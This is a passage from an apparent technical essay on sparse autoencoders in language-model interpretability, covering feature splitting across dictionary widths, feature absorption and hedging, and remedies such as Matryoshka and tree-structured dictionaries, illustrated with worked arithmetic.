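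Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, dealt with this by using a masked cosine. They calculated the cosine between two latents' activations over only the tokens on which the first latent fires, then over only those on which the second fires, and kept the larger value. In the example, the two latents have identical activations on the specific latent's four tokens, so the masked cosine is 1. They linked two latents if the value was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep their diagrams readable.

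### Base64 strings and the word "the"

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from this MLP.

One example is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent made another digit much less likely. This makes sense because two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64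 for six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text.

The latents for "the" split much further. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. The smallest dictionary already had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made the model more likely to predict words like "denominator" and "theorem" next. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for machine learning writing, which did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

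Bricken and colleagues also found latents in their small dictionaries that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because a token's initial encoding also reaches the output by a path that bypasses the MLP, so the model could learn what usually follows "P" without using MLP neurons. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many latents for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the model's predictions. They concluded that the small dictionaries had been too coarse to separate these cases.

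Small dictionaries tend to have latents for a token or for a kind of text, while large ones tend to have latents for a token in a kind of text. Latents can merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the pattern is not a simple tree. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set.

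The different predictions are good evidence that the MLP treats "the" differently in different texts, but weaker evidence that the network has no stable representation of the word. Information about "the" that holds in every text can bypass the MLP, so we should expect the MLP to handle mainly what varies. In terms of our formula, the network could carry the shared part, f(the), around the MLP and compute the interaction, h(the,c), inside it. An SAE trained only on the MLP would then find a hundred versions of "the", even though the word's initial encoding is the same vector each time.

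### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that a San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, with similar directions and more specific meanings. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents in the same region of the space. No nearby latent in the smallest dictionary was related to earthquakes, so this group represented a new concept and did not come from a split.

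Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding these, the three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million latents. The number of San Francisco latents (one, two and eleven) grew roughly in proportion to these counts, though a single example could easily be a coincidence.

The researchers also found that a concept has about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text is close to one divided by the number of working latents. If the same rule holds for a concept in a particular context, we could use it to predict which context-specific latents a dictionary will have. Suppose that coffee in cafés comes up once in 500,000 tokens and coffee on farms once in 5 million. A dictionary with 1 million working latents would probably have a latent for the first but not the second, and one with 12 million would probably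 have both. A missing latent for coffee on farms may therefore only mean that the training text rarely mentions it.

### Why the loss favours split latents

Training can favour context-specific latents even when a concept's vectors are mostly the same across contexts. We saw this with a sparsity penalty that counts active latents, and it also holds for the L1 penalty, which sums their activations.

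Suppose that a concept appears as u + 0.5w₁ in one context and as u + 0.5w₂ in another, where u, w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A dictionary could represent it in several ways:

| Latents | Squared error | Sum of activations | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along the average of the two vectors | 0.125 | 1.06 | 1 |
| One for each context | 0 | 1.12 | 1 |
| One each for u, w₁ and w₂ | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

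The average is u + 0.25w₁ + 0.25w₂, which has length √1.125, or about 1.06. Using it in place of either vector leaves an error of length √0.125. A latent for one context matches its vector, which has length √1.25, or about 1.12, with no error. The last dictionary also leaves no error, but it needs an activation of 1 for u and 0.5 for w₁ or w₂.

With λ = 0.1, the losses are about 0.23 for the average, 0.11 for the two context-specific latents and 0.15 for the last dictionary. Splitting gives a lower loss than the average until λ reaches about 2.2, where the SAE would have about the same loss with every latent off. It also gives a lower loss than the last dictionary, because the penalty for one long vector is smaller than the combined penalty for the two pieces that add up to it.

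The width of the dictionary matters when many concepts share the same contexts. Suppose ten words each appear in ten kinds of text, and each kind of text adds the same vector to every word. Ten latents for words and ten for kinds of text can represent all the combinations, while giving each combination its own latent takes 100. A narrow dictionary has room only for the first scheme, but a wide one can use the second, which has a lower penalty. This would produce the pattern that Bricken and colleagues found, even though each word contributes the same vector in every text.

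Splitting can lower the loss even when the data have no contexts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a toy dataset of two round clouds of points, for which the natural dictionary has one latent per cloud. It reports that, with clouds in 100 dimensions, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every λ up to about 7. The points in a cloud differ from its centre in many random ways, and a latent that points towards one part of the cloud can reconstruct the points there more accurately. The result also holds for an infinite sample, so more data would not prevent the splitting.

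The same work found a similar split in GPT-2 small. The model read sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The researchers looked for latents that recorded whether Mary came before or after John. One latent for each order would be enough, but according to Shi and colleagues the information was spread over at least ten. Each fired on a small group of sentences with no recognisable theme, and the groups were mostly separate. When the researchers compared SAEs, similar latents appeared more often than chance would predict, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the split.

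### The part that the dictionary leaves out

The family resemblance between the two context-specific latents in the table can be measured by their cosine, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Smolensky's original vectors for coffee in a cup and in a can have a cosine of only 0.32. The latents are similar because both contain u. A linear probe along u would read 1 in both contexts, although no latent in the split dictionary has that direction. The absence of a general latent therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general direction.

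Averaging the split latents partly recovers u. With two contexts, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with u. With ten contexts of the same form, this rises to 0.99, because every latent contains u while the context parts differ.

To do this, a researcher has to know which latents belong together, and their directions may be misleading. Suppose the concept is instead represented as 0.5u + w₁ in one context and 0.5u + w₂ in the other, so that the context contributes more than the concept does. The concept's two latents have a cosine of only 0.2, while the first has a cosine of 0.8 with the latent for a different concept in the same context, 0.5t + w₁. Grouping latents by direction would therefore put together different concepts in the same context and separate the versions of one concept. It may work better to look through the latents by hand, as Bricken and colleagues did to find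 the context-specific versions of "P".

A researcher who has found all the split latents must still count the concept as present if any one of them fires. The combinations of latents that Zhang and colleagues study require every latent to fire, which won't happen if each one fires in a different context.

Changing the training can also preserve general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) builds on Matryoshka SAEs. Training a Matryoshka SAE requires the first few latents in the dictionary to rebuild each activation vector as well as they can alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In our example, if the first group has room for only one latent, the best choice is the average of the two contexts' vectors. Later latents can add the remaining 0.25(w₁ − w₂) in one context and subtract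 it in the other. The activations add up to about 1.41, compared with 1.12 for the split dictionary, but one latent now fires in both contexts.

Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs split features substantially less than other designs, but their latents are still redundant and vary between training runs. Shi and colleagues point out that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

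### Whether splitting ever stops

An SAE might keep finding more features as its dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. The networks solved three parity problems (deciding whether the number of ones in a short list is odd or even), which limited how many meaningful features they could have. With the sparsity penalty λ at 0.01, the number of features kept growing with the dictionary. With λ at 0.1 or above, it levelled off, except that at 10 the features disappeared.

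A plausible explanation is that the L1 penalty shrinks activations. It keeps a latent at zero if its activation would otherwise be below λ/2, so a weaker penalty allows smaller variations to have their own latents.

SAEs can also fail in ways other than splitting. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on artificial data made from 256 known features. With 512 latents, splitting occurred in 5 of 20 training runs. But SAEs of this size recovered, on average, fewer than 4 per cent of the true features, and most latents did not closely match any true feature, even though the reconstruction error was very small.

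The most extensive recent measurements suggest that many general latents survive as SAEs get wider. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They assumed that each vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and derived that a wider dictionary with the right sparsity should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. A general latent lost at one width should therefore return at a larger one.

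About 70 per cent of the latents in the dictionaries of width 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match meant a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. This test is too lenient to rule out splitting. In our example, the general latent has a cosine of 0.95 with each of the two context-specific latents that replace it, so it would count as matched even though it had split.

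Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 60 per cent passed for one model and 66 per cent for the other. This is stronger evidence, but a latent could still pass after losing about half of the inputs it fires on. If a rare latent fires on a set of texts and another fires with equal strength on exactly half of them, their correlation is about 0.71.

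A further test avoids the problem by using texts with hierarchical labels, such as places within larger regions, or words that begin with "ab" within words that begin with "a". For each label, the researchers found the latent that best predicted it and scored that latent on new texts. Average scores for both general and specific labels were highest at the two largest widths.

For words that begin with "a", the general latent first lost many of its inputs and then regained them. The table gives the percentage of words with each prefix on which it fired:

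| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, an example of feature absorption. Each of these latents was roughly a specific direction plus a smaller amount of the general "a" direction, much like u + 0.5w₁ with the proportions reversed. The researchers used the widest dictionary's latents as their standard for the pure directions, so those latents are pure by definition. The figures in the table don't depend on that choice.

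Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in the narrow dictionaries and 128 in the two widest. When they gave the narrow ones 128 as well, the loss of the general latent disappeared. The number of active latents therefore seems to have contributed more to the splitting than dictionary width did.

Their explanation uses a family of features such as *pet*, *cat* and *dog*. If the SAE has one latent for the family, it learns a general pet latent. If it has two, it does best with one for *pet* plus *cat* and another for *pet* plus *dog*. If it has three and can activate two at once, it can represent *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately.

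In our table, however, using separate latents for u, w₁ and w₂ was never the best choice, because we gave the context part a fixed strength. Suppose the concept appears in the first context as u + 0.25w₁ half the time and as u + 0.75w₁ the other half. A single latent along u + 0.5w₁ leaves a squared error of 0.05 each time, whereas separate latents for u and w₁ leave none. If an SAE's loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the separate latents give a lower loss when λ is below about 0.05. In a TopK SAE, they give a lower loss as long as there is an active latent to spare.

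So a penalty that is too weak can create latents for trivial variations, and one that is too strong can merge a general feature into its specific versions. Work cited by Shi and colleagues found problems at both extremes and concluded that many commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. Peng and colleagues suspect that this is also true of Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, because their neighbouring latents have similar directions. In Peng and colleagues' own dictionaries, the median cosine between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at a width of about 33,000 to 0.008 at 131,072. They have not yet tested their predictions on other kinds of activation vector, such as residual stream activations, where the San Francisco latent split.

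### Subtypes and contexts

A dictionary with separate latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics has replaced a general concept with its subtypes. The latents for "the", by contrast, respond to the same word in different contexts.

We can distinguish a subtype latent from a context-specific one by keeping the thing itself fixed and changing its surroundings. A latent for espresso, a subtype of coffee, should still fire when someone drinks an espresso on a farm, but a latent for coffee in cafés should not. By this test, the base64 latents for letters and digits represent subtypes of token. The latent for base64 that encodes readable text is closer to a context-specific one, since the same few characters can appear in a string that encodes a sentence or in one that encodes an image.

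Splitting by subtype is compatible with stable constituents, since an *espresso* latent can mean the same thing in every context even if the dictionary has no latent for coffee in general. Splitting by context is closer to Smolensky's claim that one constituent has different patterns in different wholes. His original example mixes subtype and context, and the version with hot coffee in both the cup and the can is a purer case of context-dependence.

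Some latents appear context-specific only because of their labels. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired when a programmer had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling occurred in ordinary English. It also fired on attempts to divide by zero and other faults in programs, so "error in code" is a better label. Someone who had tested only spelling mistakes might have concluded that the model represents typos differently in different contexts. Similarly, the latent for "the" in mathematical writing also fired on words like "special" and "this" when a noun was about to follow, so "upcoming mathematical noun" might be a better label. Lormand made the same kind of objection to Smolensky's coffee vectors.

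Peng and colleagues tested only hierarchies of subtypes, so their results don't show whether a single latent for "the" would return in a dictionary with enough active latents. The same arithmetic applies to contexts as to subtypes, so the answer depends on how much the context part varies in strength. If "the" in mathematical writing always had the same vector, one latent could represent it without error, and separating the word from its context would not reduce the SAE's training loss.

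## Feature absorption

A general latent can also remain in a wide dictionary but stop firing on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE latent for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction includes some of the direction for "starts with S", so the SAE can still reconstruct the information that the word begins with S. The paper calls this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general latent's direction.

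Someone browsing the dictionary could easily miss the gap, since the usual tests of a label rarely expose a latent's failures to fire.

### Why training favours absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for the word "short", and suppose that both have length 1 and are at right angles. Since "short" always begins with S, q never occurs without p. Leaving aside everything else that the vectors encode, "short" has the vector p + q, and any other word beginning with S has the vector p. Chanin and colleagues call p the parent feature and q the child feature. Here are two ways to represent them:

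| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's encoder | p | p − q |
| Parent latent's decoder | p | p |
| Child latent's encoder | q | √2 q |
| Child latent's decoder | q | (p + q)/√2 |
| Parent and child activations on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly. With absorption, the parent latent's score on "short" is (p − q)·(p + q) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't fire. The child latent activates at √2, and √2 times its decoder direction is p + q.

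The activations on "short" add up to 2 with separate latents but only 1.41 with absorption, so the L1 penalty favours absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents favours it too, because one latent is active instead of two. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k active latents to reconstruct something else. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both L1 and TopK favour absorption even if the features vary in strength from token to token. The proof assumes that absorption doesn't harm the reconstruction, which is no longer exactly true when the two strengths vary independently.

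Absorption can also develop gradually during training. Suppose the parent latent's encoder is p − δq and the child latent's decoder points along q + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction of "short" stays exact throughout, and the activations add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This total is 2 when δ is 0, 1.62 when it is 0.5 and 1.41 when it is 1. Because the total falls continuously as δ increases, small adjustments in training can lead from separate latents to full absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' proof the total falls from 2 to 1, but part of that fall comes from letting the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1, which SAE training normally prevents.

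Absorption damages the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. A researcher can still add p by adding the decoder direction to the model's activations, but if she uses the latent's activation to detect words beginning with S, she will miss "short".

### The first-letter experiments

The first letter of a word is a convenient concept for testing SAEs because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that stated the first letters of a few words, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream vectors at that last word, using 80 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing.

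They then ran the public Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on the same vectors. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. There was usually one obvious candidate, or at most a few, and another selection method gave nearly identical results.

The probe provides a demanding standard for what the network encodes, because it had to recognise the first letters of words that were not in its training set. It could not have done this by memorising a list, so words with the same first letter must share something that a single direction can pick out.

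No SAE did as well as the probes. The kind of mistake depended strongly on L0, the number of active latents. In SAEs with a low L0, latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words (high precision, low recall). With a high L0, they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. These are averages over letters, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

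The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. However, it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Once they had removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the small S component to spell the word.

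They also tried to change the model's answer by editing the latents. For a word beginning with S, for example, they might set the S latent to zero and give the D latent its average activation on words beginning with D. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, these edits often changed the answer substantially, but the effect varied between words, from a complete change to none. Absorption would explain some of the failures, because setting the S latent to zero changes nothing if it was already zero on that word. Edits worked better with the narrower SAEs, whose letter latents were better classifiers.

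### Counting absorbed words

A latent can miss some words for reasons other than absorption. In one SAE at layer 0, for instance, one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another to those beginning with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this ordinary, harmless feature splitting, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter.

Their absorption metric therefore starts with all the latents for a letter. To find these, they train a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on, adding latents as long as each one raises the probe's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03. They then look for words that the original linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. For each such word, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent. The word counts as absorbed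 if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent that produces it has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the linear probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs of other designs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely from letter to letter. It was higher in the wider Gemma Scope dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, which is consistent with the derivation. A wide dictionary is more likely to have a latent for "short", and a strong sparsity penalty adds more to the loss when the S latent fires as well.

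Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting width and sparsity would not solve the problem. More encouragingly, Peng and colleagues' latent for words beginning with "a" recovered, but they studied vectors for whole texts, so we don't know whether such a latent would recover in the residual stream.

The metric probably underestimates absorption because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents together supply the missing direction. It also stops working from about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B onward. By then, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the position where the model will answer, so changing the word's own vector hardly affects the answer. We could therefore learn nothing about the SAE from a rate of zero in these layers. The researchers suggest a variant that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes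 to the reconstruction. This would work at every layer, but it would not show that the model uses the contribution.

### Partial absorption and tied weights

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors made from four features at right angles to each other. One feature occurred in 25 per cent of the vectors and each of the others in 5 per cent. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature, as in the table above.

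In those experiments every feature always had a strength of 1. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the SAE showed partial absorption:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent adds the two features in a fixed proportion. Judging from these activations, it supplies about 0.78 of the parent feature whenever the child feature is present. The parent latent then supplies the remainder, 0.22 or 0.12, and doesn't fire if the parent feature's strength is below 0.78. The parent latent's activation therefore doesn't reliably indicate the parent feature's strength, since a strength of 1 can produce an activation of 1.00 or 0.22, depending on whether the child feature is present.

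Partial absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. With the parent present in 95 per cent of the child's occurrences, the parent latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Partial absorption therefore does not require a strict hierarchy, which matters because many concepts occur together often but not always.

Absorption requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder to point in different directions, so one possible remedy is to tie them to the same direction. A parent latent that reads along p then scores p·(p + q) = 1 on "short" and has to fire. In the toy model with four features, tying the weights removes absorption, and the SAE recovers the true features. Tying also works with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, although the reconstruction is no longer perfect.

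These toy SAEs used an L1 penalty, and the remedy may be less reliable with TopK. If only one latent can be active, a tied latent along p + q scores 1.41 on "short" and activates instead of the parent latent, which scores 1. On other S words the tied latent scores only 0.71, so the parent latent activates. The parent latent would then fail to activate on "short" again, even though its encoder and decoder are the same.

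### Feature hedging

A wide dictionary causes absorption by having a latent for "short", but a narrower one creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately mixes some of one feature into the latent for the other.

Suppose a dictionary has room for only one latent, and one in five S words is "short". A latent along p reconstructs the other S words exactly but leaves a squared error of 1 on "short", so the average error is 0.2. Tilting the latent to p + 0.24q reduces the error on "short" to 0.55 and raises the error on the other words to only 0.05, for an average of about 0.15. The tilted latent represents "starts with S" less accurately but gives a lower loss. In a toy experiment with the same proportions, the latent that Chanin and colleagues trained was tilted by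 about a quarter, very close to the 0.24 used here.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent fires on exactly the same words as the original. The penalty can help if the child also occurs without the parent, since the tilt would then make the latent fire more often. When two features tend to avoid each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. The two faults differ as follows:

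| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Effect on the general latent | Its encoder changes but its decoder does not | Its encoder and decoder change in the same way |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, part of its decoder direction should move into one of the new latents. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected from random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

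Hedging could make a stable concept look context-dependent. If most of the coffee in the training text is in cups, the decoder direction of a narrow dictionary's coffee latent will be a mixture of coffee and cups, even if the network represents coffee with the same vector everywhere.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. They require a small group of latents to reconstruct each vector before larger groups can add to it. Suppose the smallest group contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent didn't fire on "short", the group's squared error on that word would be 2. Firing along p reduces the error to 1, so the group's reconstruction loss keeps the S latent active. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE trained on an artificial hierarchy of features showed absorption, while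 a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents recovered the true features.

This protection depends on the parent and child being in different groups. If both fit in the smallest group, they contribute to the loss just as they would in an ordinary SAE, and absorption again gives the lower loss. The smallest group in the Matryoshka SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained had about 2,000 latents, enough for some common words as well as their first letters.

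The small groups are also narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. If a group has room for only one latent, the best direction in our example is p + 0.24q rather than p. A mathematical analysis of Matryoshka training in *HiPACE* (2026) similarly concludes that the first latent will match the parent only under an additional assumption about the data or the training. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. They improved the balance by reweighting each group's loss, but both problems remained.

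Martin-Linares and Ling reduced absorption further by reusing the most valuable general latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, selected the latents in its smallest group that contributed most to the language model's predictions, and fixed the encoder directions of those latents in the next SAE. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents, which improved the absorption score of new SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The repeated training takes a lot of compute, although other researchers could reuse the core. The new SAEs' latents were also much harder to describe in words at the lowest numbers of active latents.

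### Tree-structured dictionaries

A more direct remedy is to prevent a child latent from firing unless its parent fires. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange the latents in two or four layers and give each latent in a later layer either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. If the S latent is the parent of the "short" latent, the "short" latent can't fire when the S latent is inactive.

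This rule alone would not prevent partial absorption, because the parent could fire very weakly while the child supplied most of the parent's direction. Tree SAEs therefore also have to reconstruct each vector from the first layer alone, then from the first two layers, and so on, much like a Matryoshka SAE.

A parent latent may be unrelated to its child even if it is always active when the child is. Cao and colleagues found a latent that responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a method based only on which latents fire together identified a latent for political words as its child. They propose an additional test: train a probe for the child's concept and check that the decoder directions of both latents are among the most similar to the probe. Pairs from Tree SAEs passed this test considerably more often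 than pairs from other SAEs, but some still failed.

On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and much less than ordinary TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the vectors more accurately than either. Their main drawback is unused latents, because a child latent assigned to the wrong parent may never fire. Cao and colleagues reassign such latents during training, which reduced the number of unused latents but did not eliminate them.

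### Consistency across tokens

Jin and colleagues leave the dictionary unstructured and change the loss instead. An ordinary sparsity penalty is calculated separately for each token, so it doesn't account for the S latent already representing the same feature on other tokens. For each latent, their penalty calculates the length of the vector containing that latent's activations on every token in a batch.

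Suppose a batch contains 100 S words, four of which are "short". With separate latents, the S latent activates at 1 on all 100 words, so its length is √100 = 10. The "short" latent activates at 1 on four words, so its length is √4 = 2, and the total is 12. With absorption, the S latent activates at 1 on only 96 words and the "short" latent activates at 1.41 on four, so the total is √96 + √8, or about 12.6. The new penalty is lower with separate latents, whereas the sum of the activations is lower with absorption (about 102, compared with 104). Activating the S latent on four more words adds very little to the length of a vector that already has 96 active entries.

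This penalty would also merge unrelated features if it were applied to every pair of latents. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each latent only with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and multiply the penalty by the square of the cosine between the two directions. In the example, this factor is 0.5 with absorption and 0 with separate latents. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption requires a condition on how often and how strongly the parent feature occurs alone. The condition held for 88 per cent of the pairs they checked, and the exceptions involved little absorption.

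They compared several designs with 65,536 latents on the absorption test from the SAEBench benchmark. BatchTopK, the baseline, is a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activations. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the model's vectors with the reconstructions leaves its predictions unchanged, and 0 if the reconstructions are no better than setting the vectors to zero.

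| | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Prediction score, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.147 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 | 0.098 |
| BatchTopK with consistency penalty | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.041 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.035 |

The consistency penalty removed about two thirds of the absorption in Gemma and nearly three quarters in Llama, and it barely changed reconstruction quality. Jin and colleagues argue that it offers the best balance, because Matryoshka SAEs have lower absorption but worse reconstruction. The loss in reconstruction was small at layer 12 of Gemma, and at layer 20 the two methods had the same prediction score. Hedging, which the absorption test doesn't measure, is a better reason to hesitate over Matryoshka SAEs.

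Doubling the penalty reduced absorption in Gemma to about 0.04 but lowered the prediction score to 0.952. Absorption also depends heavily on the model. In Qwen3 8B, the rate was below 0.01 even for the baseline.

Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. This is a particular concern for studying context-dependence, because if a network used slightly different vectors for coffee in cafés and coffee on farms, the penalty would make the SAE less likely to learn a separate latent for each. Finding a single coffee latent in an SAE trained this way would therefore be weak evidence that the network has a single coffee vector.

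### A readable constituent with an unreliable latent

In Smolensky's example, the coffee vectors have no active unit in common. In the first-letter experiments, by contrast, one direction picks out the letter S in "short" as well as in other words, although the latent we would naturally call "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short". Shi and colleagues treat a successful probe as fairly weak evidence about a feature, and require an intervention before concluding that the network uses it. For "short" we have both a successful probe and an intervention, in which removing the S component from the reconstruction damaged the model's answer.

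A probe can accurately detect that words begin with S even if S doesn't contribute exactly the same vector to each word. The probe needs only a high enough reading in one direction, so the contributions could differ in others. The word "short" is also a subtype of words beginning with S rather than a context in which the letter occurs.

The mechanism applies to contexts too. The context part of a coffee vector, h(coffee,c), never occurs without coffee, so it is a child feature in Chanin and colleagues' sense. If a network adds a context part whenever the coffee is in a café, an SAE with a latent for coffee in cafés can lower its loss by having the general coffee latent not fire there, even though the shared part is still present. Judging by the general latent alone, coffee in cafés would appear to have nothing in common with coffee elsewhere.

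A researcher who suspects this can project the café vectors onto the general latent's decoder direction instead of reading its activation. Absorption leaves that direction intact, so the projection is p·(p + q) = 1, the same as p·p. The projection would be a rougher measure in a real SAE, because the decoder direction of the S latent at layer 3 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with the probe.

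## Whether split features belong to the network or to the dictionary

In the first-letter experiments, a probe could detect the S direction in "short" even though the S latent did not activate, so the dictionary had missed information that was present in the network. It is rarely this clear whether a split comes from the network or the dictionary. If an SAE has separate latents for coffee in cafés and coffee on farms, there are at least three possible explanations.

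The network may have one direction for coffee and add a modifier for each context. The sparsity term then favours latents that combine the coffee direction with a modifier. The network may instead have separate encodings for the two contexts, with little in common. Or its coffee vectors may form a continuous curve, which the dictionary divides among several latents because each latent has only one direction.

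Suppose that an SAE has four latents for a concept, one per context. An idealised version of each explanation looks like this:

| | Shared direction | Separate encodings | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | u + 0.5w, with a different w in each context | Four vectors at right angles | Points at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees on a circle |
| Cosine between two latents | 0.8 for every pair | 0 for every pair | 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for the two ends |
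| Share of each vector's squared length along the average direction | 85% | 25% | 93% for the middle two, 50% for the ends |
| Latents after training with a new random seed | The same four | The same four | Possibly points at other angles |

The four latents reconstruct these vectors perfectly in every column, so we can't infer which explanation is right from a low reconstruction error. A real network could also use a curve for one concept and separate encodings for another.

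### Moving latents between dictionaries

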